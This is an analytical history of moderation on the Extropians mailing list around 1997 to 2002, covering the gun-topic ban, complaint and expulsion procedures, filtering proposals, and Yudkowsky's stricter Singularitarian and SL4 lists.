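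More posts followed on Monday 14 June, most of them in a thread called "High-tech weaponry". Within about three and a half hours, Lorrey discussed the stopping power of different calibres, a subscriber called CountZero joked that he couldn't hit a barn with a .45, and another, den Otter, suggested fitting guns with cameras. Dees told den Otter to try selling them to criminals. In a separate thread, Phillips set out a numbered argument about whether violent criminals keep their gun rights, and invited Lorrey and Dees to respond.

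On the evening of 15 June Newstrom replied publicly to all six people in 13 minutes. Each notice quoted More's announcement, Burch's ruling and the offending words. Newstrom then said he was sorry to see the person violate the gun ban, would miss their interesting posts for the next three months, and hoped they would resubscribe in September. The next day he sent a seventh notice, to a subscriber who had remarked on how Britain treats people seen with guns.

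It is hard to tell whether Newstrom was helping ExI or making fun of it. He had once tried to set up a rival to the list's private court to make a point, and his signature listed "Legal Hacker" among his occupations, though he may only have meant that his hacking was lawful. The notices can be read equally well as evidence or satire, because he gave a one-line joke the same solemn farewell as a long political argument.

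The ruling was also hard to apply as written. Each notice raised the subject of guns in an existing thread, so Newstrom himself had broken the ban seven times. In a notice headed "G*n cam", Newstrom (1999) congratulated den Otter on a "nice touch" in trying to avoid the ban by misspelling the word with an asterisk. A day later More wrote about "the g-issue", presumably to comply with his own officers' rule.

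Only Phillips and the subscriber writing about Britain had clearly continued the political argument that led to the ban. Apart from Dees's remark about criminals, the others were mostly discussing or joking about hardware. Yudkowsky's proposal of 28 May might have exempted them, since a camera on a gun is technology, though not quite ultratechnology.

### Burch on property and due process

Some of the accused appealed. In *Thank you* (1999), sent shortly before midnight on 16 June, More thanked the great majority who had kept to the moratorium and complained that a few people were overreacting. He insisted that ExI would not back down, but he had learned from Burch that enforcement was harder than it looked. He promised to remove those who had "clearly and deliberately" ignored the ban. Although More did not present it as a softening, this relaxed the ruling considerably, because the ruling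 had not required proof of intent.

Burch, who was busy with a client's case, sent a hurried update on 17 June. He was reviewing his own records, private emails from the people concerned, and two "indictments" by Newstrom and another subscriber, Jeff Davis, whom he thanked on behalf of "the court" for their assistance.

Yudkowsky told Burch that he was taking it too seriously. He said the list would do better if Burch expelled offenders immediately and with little justification, since everyone knew what an offending post was. He recommended a warning and then expulsion, because the decision was reversible and "no matter how badly you screw up, you can't hurt anyone". Newstrom also objected to the formality. He said he had only posted messages to the list, and that Burch was turning simple moderation into "full-blown court drama". Four months earlier, Newstrom had lamented that the Extropians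 couldn't make private law work.

Burch answered early on 18 June. He apologised to Newstrom for the word "indictment", which came from his own work, but he thought it fitted. Under English common law, and in parts of the United States until the twentieth century, private citizens could prosecute crimes. Libertarians like private prosecution because it leaves less to the state, and Burch thought that Newstrom and Davis had acted in the same spirit. The comparison is slightly generous to them, because private prosecutors usually had to spend their own time and money on a case, which discouraged weak ones, while Newstrom spent about two minutes on each notice.

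Burch then defended the slow procedure. He said the list was ExI's private property, and that he and More could "basically do whatever we want with the list, I suppose". ExI's 1998 rules had claimed as much. But if they used this power arbitrarily, he argued, people would stop associating with ExI, and its membership and influence would dwindle. They therefore tried to consult the people affected before acting. In this case, he said, he had considered the purpose of the moratorium and what each person had known and intended, and had then consulted More.

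This is a defence of due process that doesn't depend on anyone having a right to it. A shop may refuse to serve anyone it likes, but it will soon lose other customers if it throws people out at random. Yudkowsky had considered only the harm to the person expelled, which is small because that person could still read the list's public archive. Burch was concerned with the harm to ExI when everyone else saw the expulsion and wondered who would be next.

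But on that reasoning, the procedure has to be visible. If ExI had removed all seven people unfairly and lost no one else, the effect on it would have been small. The threat Burch described comes from onlookers, and a hearing can't reassure them if they don't see it. Burch took much of his evidence by private email and kept his decision to himself until he could carry it out.

Speed also mattered because ExI was losing members whether or not it acted, as More had written that the gun threads put people off the list. Burch did not decide until the seventh day of a fourteen-day ban. Yudkowsky was wrong that everyone knew what an offending post was, as the flechette case shows, but giving a warning first, as he suggested, would have dealt with the jokes in a few minutes.

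Burch wrote that he had More's approval for the decision, would implement it that day, and would post a report in the evening. The report has not been found, so it is unknown whom he removed, if anyone. Lorrey and Dees were both arguing on the list again by late September, but a three-month removal would have ended on 18 September, so either could have been removed and then returned.

### Closing the list or dividing it

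While Burch was gathering evidence, More was considering whether ExI should keep the list at all. In *Improving the Extropians list* (1999), posted an hour before Newstrom's first notice, he asked for suggestions instead of complaints. He wrote that the list had some excellent content buried under "piles of low value verbiage", and that he did not particularly want to show the list to intelligent, mature newcomers. He mentioned moderation, stricter rules, and separate lists or message boards for different subjects.

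Just after midnight on 17 June, More went further and suggested shutting the list down while ExI reconsidered its purpose, and immediately replacing it with another where people could post anything except libel. He admitted that this would at first be little more than a change of name. It would have helped ExI because Lorrey and Dees would no longer have been arguing on what people took for its main list, but readers would have received the same messages as before.

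In the second part of the plan, ExI would start a set of lists on particular topics, each with clear rules, and people could discuss guns on one devoted to political freedom. More asked subscribers to propose the topics, and warned that some would be hard to separate, such as AI and other computer technology. Ten days earlier, Newstrom (1999) had made a similar proposal in *ExI: Should we subdivide the list?* He wanted a list for each of the main Extropian Principles, with guns under self-direction, so that people who disliked one legitimate topic could still follow the rest.

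More had been trying to build something like this for a year. In June 1998, soon after he announced his plan for an open list and a members' list, he outlined a network of specialist lists called NodeNet in *New lists* (1998). He suggested 21 topics, including approaches to artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, life extension and the singularity. None was about guns, and the closest to politics was law.

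Two days later, More (1998) explained in *NodeNet forums* how it would work. Each list would have a NodeMaster, who would invite experts and decide which applicants could post. The experts and accepted applicants would be Participants, and other subscribers would be Observers, who could read everything but not post. Observers could send messages to the NodeMaster or any Participant, who could forward them to the list. Apart from a few invited experts, only ExI members could subscribe.

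The design saved labour because a NodeMaster judged each person once instead of approving every message. Outsiders could still get ideas onto the list. If it had 20 Participants, an outsider had to persuade only one of them, so no single gatekeeper could keep a good idea out. But the design reversed the default on the Extropians list, where people could post until somebody removed them. Expertise also does not guarantee good behaviour, even when experts discuss their own field.

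Dividing the list could also have left each part too quiet. In August 2000, a busy month, the whole list carried about 53 messages a day. Split evenly among 21 topics, that would be two or three a day each, about as many as the entire list carried in June 1994, when it had nearly died. Specialist lists might have attracted new writers, and most subscribers would have joined several, but some of the 21 would probably have failed. More was aware of the danger to the community and hoped for a website where people could view all the forums in one place.

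NodeNet failed because hardly anyone would do the work. In 1998 More had blamed a lack of volunteers, and a year later he wrote that the idea "so far has not worked out". In another message that night, he said he would have to rebuild ExI's online community himself unless someone able and persistent volunteered. A subscriber had donated generously, but ExI still had debts, and More was spending all his ExI time on a biotechnology conference. He told subscribers to hold him accountable if they saw no progress by late August, when he expected to be working a "mere" 50 hours a week outside ExI. The list stayed open until 2003.

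### Leitl's two lists and his ranking matrix

Leitl's first proposal needed only one volunteer, a moderator, and he had offered to do the job himself. ExI would run a moderated list and an unmoderated one. The moderator would send the good messages to the first list and the rest to the second. Anyone who subscribed to both would receive every message, so the moderator could not suppress anything.

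Leitl joked that he would be a "very fashistoid moderator", apparently meaning fascistic. Crocker, who called himself one of the list's more radical libertarians, supported him anyway. He thought Leitl's politics were more European than his own but wasn't worried that they would affect Leitl's choices. E. Shaun Russell agreed, and blamed the list's decline on people who had joined within the past year and ranted about "half-baked opinions". Newcomers can't be the whole explanation, since Burch had also posted about guns.

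Anders Sandberg, a Swedish subscriber, passed on advice from Alexander Bard, who ran a successful list in Sweden. Bard saved up interesting topics to introduce when conversation flagged, slowed the list down when it got too busy, and occasionally purged boring, disruptive or silent members. Sandberg thought the purges were perhaps too strict, but liked the idea that a list needs gardening.

Leitl himself thought the paired lists were flawed because they forced everyone to accept one person's idea of quality. On 27 June, the day after the gun ban was due to end, he described an alternative he had worked out with another subscriber, Cris Rasch. Each reader would score every other subscriber, and the list's software would use those scores to set how much of each author's mail that reader received.

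With 1,000 subscribers, this would take a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million scores. At two bytes each, they would fill about two megabytes, which was manageable even in 1999. All scores would start at zero and most would stay there, so the software could save space by storing only the nonzero ones. Every message would come with two links or commands, one to raise the author's score by a point and one to lower it.

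A score of zero or more let everything through. At -1 the reader received every second message from that author, and at -2 every third. In general, a score of -*n* lets through one message in *n* + 1. Suppose that Ben posts 12 messages a day and Ann is tired of him:

| Ann's score for Ben | Share she receives | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 12 |
| -1 | 1/2 | 6 |
| -2 | 1/3 | 4 |
| -3 | 1/4 | 3 |
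| -5 | 1/6 | 2 |
| -11 | 1/12 | 1 |

Ann's first click spares her six messages a day, her second two more, and her third one more. No score blocks Ben completely, so Ann will notice if he improves and can raise his score again. The scheme was much easier to use than the filters of 1993, which required readers to type a command.

But the program would hold back messages by count, so Ann might miss Ben's one good message of the day and receive six bad ones. It could also deliver the second half of an argument without the first. Raising a favourite author's score from zero would do nothing, since Ann already receives everything that author writes.

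Replies are a bigger problem. Suppose Carl answers every message from Ben and quotes it in full. If Ann scores only Ben at -1, she still reads every word he writes, half of it twice. If she scores both men at -1, she misses one of Ben's messages only when the program holds back both the original and Carl's reply. Assuming the two are independent, this happens 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time, so three quarters of what Ben writes still reaches her. With both men at -2, she misses 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and still gets more than half. In the gun threads, Dees's message of 7 June contained all of Lorrey's, which contained nearly all of Phillips's, so a reader who had marked down Lorrey and Phillips would still have received both of them through Dees.

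The scores also apply to people, not subjects, so a reader who liked Lorrey's posts on space travel but not on guns could not have recorded that preference. Leitl proposed an agreed set of keywords to solve this, such as SPACE and GUNS. The software would return any message without a keyword to its author, with the current list of keywords. This would have helped when authors labelled their messages honestly, but a conversation that began under SPACE could be about guns by the tenth reply. Phillips had headed his message of 4 June with both META and GUNS, so readers who wanted only news about the mailing list could not have received it without the material on guns.

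Leitl was fairly certain that somebody could adapt Mailman, a free list-management program, to do all this. He asked whether anyone saw obvious flaws, but no reply has turned up.

### The return of the gun threads

By the end of September, Lorrey and Dees were arguing about guns again. John Grigg thought it wrong and contrary to Extropian ideals to ban any topic, though he remembered scrolling past many long posts by the two men. He suspected that each felt obliged to answer every argument, even those he had answered before, for the sake of undecided readers.

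If Grigg was right, a two-week ban was unlikely to work for long, because the undecided readers would still be there when it ended. He suggested a formal debate on the list, chaired by Burch, with a fixed number of turns, rebuttals and closing statements. This was better than most of the ideas from June, because it would have let both men stop without seeming to have run out of answers. Lorrey was willing, but said he would prefer an opponent who brought information instead of "curses and personal attacks". He then replied at length to Grigg's remarks about guns.

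On 5 February 2000 Julian Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, asked whether there was a moderated or filtered version of the list, without the paranoiacs and the Area 51 enthusiasts. Twelve days later a subscriber who signed as KPJ complained that the gun "Jihad" had returned. KPJ (2000), in *[JIHAD] The Guns*, begged the others not to join in, pointing out that some of them paid for their internet access. He suggested a filter that counted insults and value judgments, which would have caught Dwayne's "Go bite me" but not polite messages about guns. He also asked what had happened to the list software of the "Olden Days", which had let subscribers choose what not to receive and which ExI had given up in 1995.

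In January 2001, Burch described another outbreak as mild compared with earlier "gun battles". That June, Dees and Lorrey argued about the rights of minors. Dees asked whether Lorrey wanted infants driving, and Lorrey replied that minors already drive cars and tractors, which he considered at least as dangerous as guns.

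## Complaints about insults and the limits of expulsion

Banning a subject also silenced people who had done nothing wrong. ExI could instead try to control who posted. In 1997 it considered charging people to post, and in 1998 it adopted a procedure for removing those who insulted others.

### Charging people to post

At the end of November 1997 a subscriber complained that the quality of the list had not improved in their year on it. More replied that ExI would soon allow only its members to post, though anyone could still read the list.

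The same day, Geoff Smith objected that paying to join a discussion had a "culty feel" and that members could make noise too. Another subscriber pointed out that an email list takes almost no effort to run. More answered that effort wasn't the point and that he wanted posting to be a benefit of joining, because ExI could not survive much longer on its old membership numbers. Although the plan came up in reply to a complaint about noise, More defended it mainly as a way to raise money.

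Crocker doubted that members got much for their dues. More (1997) replied in *Member benefits, list changes, ExI* that members who attended ExI's latest conference had in effect paid $5 for everything else, since dues were then at a low of $30 and members got $25 off the conference. But dues were now $95, so the same discount would have left them paying $70 for everything else.

Late on 1 December More (1997), in *New option*, suggested leaving the list open and adding a second one for members, with a name that had "the appropriate elitist ring to it". Hanson (1997), in *New option*, much preferred this, and compared charging for the list to the regulation of American railways. He said regulators had made the railways subsidise passengers from freight profits. When lorries began to take the freight, the regulators kept the subsidy and would not let the railways cut their freight prices, and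 the railways went out of business. Hanson thought ExI would be in the same position if it made people who wanted a mailing list pay for its other good works. Anyone could start a rival list, so he thought the charge could not be very high, and $95 seemed far too much.

Crocker replied that Hanson had misidentified the product. Crocker said he could set up a list that night for free, but nobody would care, because people wanted "the time and attention of a few people", including More, Natasha Vita-More, Hanson and Anders Sandberg. He argued that the rest would follow them anywhere, and that a free list without them would be as useless as the Usenet group alt.extropians had become. He considered ExI's name its other asset, since readers would assume that ExI approved of any list its website linked to. He was even willing to pay higher dues if ExI used the money to hire someone to summarise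 the economic debates for David Friedman and bring back his answers.

Crocker's account of what makes a list valuable is better than Hanson's, but it doesn't show that ExI could charge for the list. ExI owned the name, but the people who made the list valuable could leave. Hanson was one of the attractions Crocker listed, and he had just called the price far too high. If he and two or three others had moved to a free list, most of the value would have gone with them.

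Crocker's argument also applies to insults, though he did not say so. If a handful of people attract everyone else, an insult that drives one of them away harms the list far more than losing an ordinary subscriber would. But when one of these people does the insulting, the owners have a strong reason to ignore it.

Harry Hawk, the list's former manager, suggested that ExI hire a few PhDs to screen every post and charge enough to cover their pay. Another subscriber wanted to reserve posting for members but make basic membership free. Kathryn Aegis supported two lists because newcomers had few other places to learn by arguing with more advanced thinkers.

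ExI chose the two-list plan, and More announced it in May 1998. The existing list would become Extropians-Open, and members would also get a second list, Extropians-Select, for discussing ideas in depth and working out how to spread them. ExI had therefore decided to allow on its main list the arguments that its 1996 welcome message had discouraged.

### The complaint procedure of 1998

The rules that Burch posted in August 1998 banned flame wars and "personalistic sarcasm, taunts and insults", and made expulsion the penalty. Any subscriber could complain, as could any two ExI directors acting together. The complainant had to identify the message and certify that he had tried in good faith to settle the matter privately. ExI ignored complaints that lacked either part. To make private settlement possible, the rules treated subscribing as consent to receive messages from other subscribers about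 personal disputes, and leaving the list withdrew that consent.

If the complaint was in order, ExI would first try to mediate off the list. It would then either expel the accused or tell the complainant that it would do nothing. The loser could appeal to a panel of ExI members who were not officers or directors, and the panel's decision was final.

Each step had a weakness. ExI picked the panel itself and could report that it had been unable to form one. Two directors could bring a complaint that their own organisation would then judge. The last clause gave subscribers no right to insist on any of these steps, because ExI depended on volunteers and could not promise they would have time.

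Requiring people to try to settle a dispute privately first was sensible, since many quarrels between strangers come from misreading and one friendly email can end them. It also burdened the injured party, who had to write politely to somebody who had just abused him in public. The bigger weakness was that the new rules let officers only expel someone or do nothing, even if they thought an insult deserved a week's suspension. The list's private court of 1993 could give warnings and suspend people for a day or three.

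The procedure also suited some kinds of offence better than others. A month after it took effect, Aegis (1998) denied in *My status with ExI* that inappropriate emails had caused her to leave ExI, but called a recent thread about "babes" inexcusable. She thought any apologies should go to the whole list rather than to her. Her complaint was about how a group had talked, which is hard to turn into a charge against one author over one message.

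In June 2000 More tried persuasion after Brian Manning Delaney, writing on another list, made accusations against people on the Extropians list. More copied his reply to the Extropians so that they would know about the accusations, and asked everybody, himself included, to respond as neutrally as possible, if at all. Within two days Yudkowsky had called Delaney an idiot and written that the list would improve immensely if it adopted a policy of "kicking idiots off". Under the 1998 rules, this call for stricter enforcement was grounds for a complaint. Grigg (2000) quoted Yudkowsky's remarks and asked whether name-calling was good. He conceded that Delaney had been insulting too, and said he was still waiting for Delaney to apologise to Natasha Vita-More.

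### Burch's case for ignoring people

In January 2001, after a few more threads about guns, Burch explained why he no longer expected expulsion to help much. He called the list's troubles a "tragedy of the commons", the economists' term for the overuse of a shared resource when each user gets all the benefit of taking more but bears only a little of the harm.

Burch wrote that expulsion did not help because on several occasions the person had subscribed again from a new address. Checking new subscribers would take too much work, might mean prying into their backgrounds, and would be easy to evade. Nobody had invented software that could recognise a bad post. The only remaining control was the judgment of the people who might reply, since writers who got no answer usually went away. He asked list members to treat the "single-issue obsessive" as a test of their own rationality.

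Burch recognized that subscribers came and went, and that a new one would not know which writers were repeat offenders. He wanted regulars to explain this to newcomers by private email.

Ignoring someone only works if nearly everybody does it. Suppose a list has 300 subscribers, of whom 280 recognise the offender and never answer him, while 20 are new. If each newcomer has a one in ten chance of replying to a given provocation, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. The offender therefore gets a reply about 88 per cent of the time, even though 93 per cent of subscribers ignore him. A private warning can stop a newcomer's second reply but usually comes too late for the first, and other newcomers will join the next month. ExI could have named the offenders in its welcome message, but that would also have been a public insult.

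Burch's point about new addresses also suggests that expelling a determined troublemaker can make him harder to ignore. When he returns under a different name, even the regulars don't know to ignore him until they recognise his style. Leaving him on the list under his old name at least lets the others judge him by his reputation.

Expulsion works better against people who care about their reputations. A regular with years of posts could return under an alias, but he would have to give up his standing or reveal himself. Burch was thinking mostly of obsessives, but the quarrels that followed were between regulars.

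One came three months later, when John Marlow claimed that he offered criticism while his opponent made personal attacks. Brian Atkins answered that Marlow seemed unable to learn from the feedback he was getting from "pretty much everyone here". If Atkins was right, nearly everyone on the list was responding to Marlow instead of ignoring him.

### The quarrel over Afghanistan

The dispute that tested ExI's rules most severely grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the American war in Afghanistan. Samantha Atkins, a programmer and regular contributor, criticised American foreign policy at length. John Clark, a list member for about eight years, was among those who objected.

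By late October the argument was already personal. Bokov (2001), in *Guys, take it easy on Sam. She IS an Extropian*, assured the others that Atkins sounded like a radical leftist only when discussing economics or geopolitics. Yudkowsky found this condescending and thought she could hold her own against the entire list. Lorrey replied that she had not shown the rationality Yudkowsky credited her with, and complained that she often used the word "asshole". Clark wrote that she had the "childish idea" that the man in the street was basically wise. Atkins answered with the substance of her case, that the United States had carried out assassinations, supported puppet regimes and damaged other countries' economies without any legitimate reason.

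Many messages in the November thread "Ad hominem? I think not." were forceful without being abusive. Clark asked Charlie Stross, a British writer who wanted to address the causes of terrorism, whether, if a man were chasing him with a bloody axe, he would appoint a committee to study the man's background or shoot him. Yudkowsky replied that both sides in practically every war could have said the same. He accepted that the war might be just but was disturbed that people treated any criticism of an argument for it as a personal insult. Brian Williams, who supported the war, went through a numbered list of claims about it and rejected most of them without attacking anybody.

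Other posts of Clark's went further. On 21 November Jeff Davis, who had helped to report violations of the gun ban, listed some of Clark's words as "puke, spewage, idiot". Davis was hostile to Clark, but Burch also mentioned that Clark had called Atkins an idiot, and Clark later admitted that he had been intemperate. Davis thought that several respected subscribers had commented on this far too carefully. He blamed the list's owners most, because he thought their failure to insist on adult behaviour was destroying ExI's reputation, and his remedy was "behave or be gone".

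Two hours later Russell (2001), in *List Rules Part 1*, answered as the list's administrator. He was not happy about the attacks, but he had seen nothing bad enough to deal with "in an authoritarian manner", and nobody had complained to him. He said that "a spontaneous order of sorts" had always settled things in the long run, and that the general consensus favoured leaving the list alone except in extreme cases, such as the gun moratorium. He also doubted that the quarrel was ruining ExI's reputation and asked Davis to explain how.

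The statement that nobody had complained was true for less than two and a half hours, until Atkins told Russell to consider her message a formal complaint against Clark and Lorrey. The list had a rule against personal attacks, and Atkins wrote that "either the rule means something or it doesn't". Russell had explained that he would forward any serious matter to More, and that More, Burch and the board would decide what to do. Atkins described this process as a bureaucracy that would prefer not to be bothered.

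Davis added his own formal request for a poll because he doubted the consensus. By now he had softened considerably, since he shared the blame with everyone who had seen the problem and done nothing, and he suggested that ExI might return an offensive post to its author for rewriting. As an example of the damage, he told Russell that a subscriber called Paul Hughes had quit, reporting that his friends thought the Extropians were fascists.

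The next day a newcomer, Dave Forsey, described his impression of the list. He was a former professor of computer graphics who had been reading for a few months without posting. He thought "fascist" was stretching it, but the list seemed to him full of "techno-religious ideologues", and he stayed only because the digest format let him throw away 90 per cent of it. This is one person's opinion, and he did not mention insults, but it shows that a newcomer who ignores the bad posts may still judge the whole group by them, which Burch's advice does not address.

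On the evening of 23 November Atkins announced that she would no longer write about Afghanistan on the list. Stross urged her to go on, calling her the most intelligent and helpful commentator the list had on the subject. Atkins said she was not skilful enough to do any more good and did not want to harden people's attitudes further.

Burch spoke for ExI the following morning. In *The War on the List*, Burch (2001) agreed with Clark on almost every point about the war and considered some of Atkins's views dangerous. He suspected that she had been provocative herself, though he had only skimmed the threads. He still ruled that Clark's language was "over the line". Burch had once called Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, "a dangerous moron", but he held that this was allowed because Rifkin did not subscribe to the list. The distinction fits the rule's purpose, which was to keep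 subscribers talking to each other, though it seems arbitrary as a matter of manners.

He also admitted that he had been angry at another subscriber, Amara, over her posts, because he admired her and could not understand how someone so intelligent could be so wrong. This explains the quarrel more convincingly than the obsessive troublemaker he described in his January message. It also means that advice to ignore people was least likely to work where the list most needed it, because regulars don't want to ignore someone whose opinion they value.

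Burch announced no penalty and ended with a plea for civility. A kind of order had emerged, much as Russell predicted, but because the complainant stopped talking. Spontaneous order isn't necessarily good, and the easiest way to restore calm on a discussion list may be for the more sensitive party to give up. By Crocker's 1997 reasoning, her silence could have been a serious loss, at least if Stross was right about her.

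### Zero tolerance

ExI responded a little late, announcing a "zero tolerance policy" on attacks on a person's character in its December newsletter. Crocker called this a "zero-intelligence policy" because it replaced human judgment with a blind rule. Russell answered that judgment is prone to bias, and that the rule had to apply to everyone from Sandberg to the newest subscriber. He had a point, since administrators who decide case by case will find it easier to forgive people they admire.

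Robert Bradbury thought an insult could help someone by shocking them into reconsidering a terrible idea. He said he would have deserved one for his own proposed response to the September attacks. Russell replied that people could call the proposal plain wrong and explain why, but that if they called Bradbury an idiot, he could only agree. Two weeks earlier Bradbury had opposed insults, promising to filter out anybody who made unprovable assertions about another person's worth. In the same message he said he couldn't find any written rules of behaviour, although Russell had promised three days before to post them.

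More then disowned the newsletter's phrase, writing on 11 December that the List Rules did not mention zero tolerance. A subscriber who maliciously attacked another would be warned and then suspended, and if many people lost their tempers at once, ExI might suspend the topic. Friends could insult each other in fun, and anyone could call Osama bin Laden "a hairy stupid goat". But once a message appeared to break the rule, its author would have to show that it was harmless. This was stricter than More's position during the gun ban, when he had promised to remove only people who had clearly and deliberately ignored it. His policy also restored the milder penalties that the 1998 procedure lacked. Crocker withdrew his objection. Natasha Vita-More noted this with relief, then asked whether anyone had something productive to say about the newsletter.

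Crocker had a more basic disagreement with the rule. He did not believe verbal abuse was real, and thought a person harmed by words had only himself to blame. Yudkowsky replied that words can harm children, and also adults who have had no chance to develop the strength to resist. After six weeks of argument, he did not expect the list ever to agree about civility. He concluded that only its owners could settle the matter, even though the group admired spontaneous order.

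The rule did nothing about hostility towards people outside the list. On 23 December, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *One humanity, all in the same boat* that the "xenophobia" on the list was making him feel sick and that he was seriously considering leaving. He warned that outsiders would hold all transhumanists responsible for it. He wanted newcomers to know that these were the views of the people "who are *still* posting" after others had given up months before, not those of the majority.

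If he was right, ignoring offensive posts has a drawback that Burch had not considered, because when most people keep quiet, the few who don't seem to speak for everybody. Yudkowsky therefore asked subscribers who agreed with him to post "Me too!", a kind of message the 1996 rules had forbidden. Enough of them answered that he thanked them two days later, adding that he had not meant to drive the opposing view off the list.

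By early January Atkins and Clark were arguing about Afghanistan again, and one subscriber suggested a temporary moratorium on the subject. Clark described his earlier remarks as "intemperate even if quite correct". He then asked the people who had worried about ExI's reputation what they thought of a new post, whose author saw a real possibility that the American government was behind the September attacks. The question was fair, because a polite conspiracy theory can embarrass an organisation at least as much as an insult. Taken seriously, Davis's concern for reputation would have required ExI to police opinions as well as manners. Clark half expected ExI to remove him for asking.

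The new policy did not reduce the volume either. One subscriber counted about 2,100 messages that January, or 68 a day, more than in the busy August of 2000. That spring people debated a limit on how much one person could post. A supporter conceded that counting messages was "a poor metric" but thought it better than none. His critic said that another list he belonged to carried 50 to 100 messages a day without moderation and did very well.

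### After the Institute

The successor list, extropy-chat, continued after ExI closed in 2006. The 1998 disciplinary procedure had allowed only ExI to expel subscribers and had drawn appeal panels from ExI's members, while the final step in Russell's version was ExI's directors. After the closure, whoever controlled the software could still remove a subscriber, but there was no board to consult or membership to hear an appeal.

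Clark was still posting after the Institute closed. In 2002 he had wondered whether he was about to lose his place on the Extropians list, and 24 years later he sent a message titled *A Social Network For AI Agents, although humans are free to observe* (Clark, 2026) to its successor, ExI Chat. This does not show how strictly anyone moderated the successor in between. He had also started his own list, Extropolis, which was as easy to do as Hanson had said in 1997, and he sent the same message there.

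## Separate lists for discussing the singularity

Subscribers unhappy with the Extropians list could also start their own, and several did so long before Clark. In September 1998 one subscriber had just created a list about superintelligence and how to achieve it. A reply, *Singularity mailing list* (1998), recommended another list, transtopia, for people who wanted practical ways to prepare for the singularity or survive it. Yudkowsky then started two lists, in 1999 and 2000, with much stricter rules than ExI's.

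### The Singularitarian list

On 5 April 1999, some weeks before he called for a ban on guns and politics as topics, Yudkowsky (1999) invited the Extropians to apply for a new list that would open on 11 April, in *LIST: Singularitarians*. The attached charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", which must be a slip, because 11 April was a Sunday that year and 11 March was a Thursday.

The charter warmly calls the Extropians list the new list's "original parent". But Yudkowsky wrote that people kept complaining that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, that nobody taking part had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many poor posts.

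The complaint about resources explains much of his design. He wanted to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers", who would be too busy to read through a thread about guns. He therefore approved every member himself. Applicants sent him their intended first post, a reason why he should be begging them to join, or details such as their skills and the names of people who could vouch for them. He admitted that his standards were not "fair", because they depended on supply and demand. The movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with a vague interest and apply them most strictly to enthusiasts with nothing to contribute yet. He feared a "nightmare scenario" in which enthusiastic idiots argued with every post on ideological grounds until the serious members left.

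More's NodeNet had failed for lack of volunteers, a problem Yudkowsky avoided by planning a single list and doing the work himself.

He answered questions four days later in *Singularitarians policy* (1999). He said he would accept someone who never posted, provided that person was trying to bring about the singularity. People who were merely curious would get only a weekly summary, which he was considering sending to the Extropians with the names and proprietary ideas removed. He reasoned that curious readers would be only slightly more helpful on the list than off it, and that their presence would make other members less willing to share their plans. He also required members to be able to spell, mainly as an easy test of "cluefulness", but excused people who were not writing in their own language.

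### One response and one reply

Most messages were supposed to be announcements, and Yudkowsky allowed extended discussion only of actual projects and businesses. A member could post an opinion under the label ARTICLE. Somebody could then post a response and the author could answer it, after which the exchange had to stop. Yudkowsky borrowed this format from an academic journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints other researchers' comments on an article along with the author's answer. A critic who wanted to continue could go to the Extropians list, or wait until a week after the original article and write a counter-article of equal quality. Members could hold a vote on who had "won".

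Under this rule, two people who disagreed could exchange at most three messages a week. It also made stopping less embarrassing, since nobody looked beaten for going quiet when the rules required it. But the author always had the last word, and a critic with a short follow-up question had to write an essay to ask it.

The label RATN was for pointing out an error of logic or fact in someone else's message. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could effectively outlaw flames, and he seems to have hoped RATN would make them more useful. The objector was to begin by naming the fallacy, if it had a name. Other members were encouraged to say who was right, so that whoever it was could leave the argument without appearing to concede.

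This was kinder to the person under attack than ExI's 1996 rules, under which he was supposed to keep quiet and the accusation went unanswered. But every bystander's verdict was another message to the whole list, and the bystanders could be wrong, especially if Yudkowsky had chosen them for sharing his aims. Being told in public that your reasoning is faulty may also be no more welcome than a plain insult.

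Yudkowsky wrote that his posting policies were not absolute and that he had no authority over other Singularitarians. Members who had proved themselves could treat the topic list as a suggestion. But he reserved the right to remove anyone who reasoned badly or could not stay on topic, and to refer them gently to the Extropians.

### What the charter excluded

The charter prohibited discussion of whether a future is desirable in principle. It also excluded self-improvement techniques, philosophy, ethics and morality, and in general any question that did not affect an immediate choice about a reachable goal. Members could still briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or mention a principle as a good one to popularise. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them back to the Extropians list.

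The Singularitarian list existed to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible", and whether anybody should do that depends on whether the resulting future would be good. By excluding that question, Yudkowsky also excluded debate about whether the list's purpose was wise. A member could object briefly to one company's plan to build an AI, but could not easily argue that all such plans were premature.

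Two exceptions offered possible ways around this restriction. Articles could deal with general strategy, so a member might have presented the case for going more slowly as strategic advice. Members could also argue at length about any singularity topic too sensitive for public discussion, regardless of the other rules. But neither exception allowed a member to ask openly whether the singularity was a good idea.

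Yudkowsky's best defence is that a group can't get much done if it reopens the question of its purpose every week. ExI had discouraged debate about "the basics" for the same reason. ExI's basics included life extension and free markets, but Extropians could still discuss whether the singularity was desirable. The Singularitarian charter also treated its desirability as a basic.

Referring the question elsewhere also separated the people who would discuss it from those who might act on the answer. A tycoon with ten minutes a day would read the short practical list and miss the objections on the long one. This did little harm in 1999 if Yudkowsky was right that nobody on the Extropians list had the resources to do anything, but it would have mattered more if his recruiting had succeeded.

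### Shock Level Four

Yudkowsky's other list, SL4, had a less restrictive purpose. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, its first message went out on 6 February 2000. Assange had asked for a moderated version of the Extropians list the day before, but there is no known connection between the two events. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit where Yudkowsky became a research fellow, was founded that July.

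"SL4" stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to show how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Level 2 includes galactic exploration, and level 4 concerns superhuman intelligence. An introduction to the scale, *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels* from the nanotechnology organisation Foresight Institute, told readers they had probably found their level when lower ones seemed boring and higher ones "flaky".

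In October 2000 Yudkowsky noted that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated them, but he had meant the levels to measure what no longer shocked them. By his measure, New Agers were at about level -3 because pyramids could still impress them.

The scale was useful in practice because someone who has just heard of superintelligence will want to discuss whether it is possible before discussing how to make it safe. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber recalls Yudkowsky arguing that most people can't think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know. Yudkowsky started SL4 for those who could discuss the most shocking ideas coherently.

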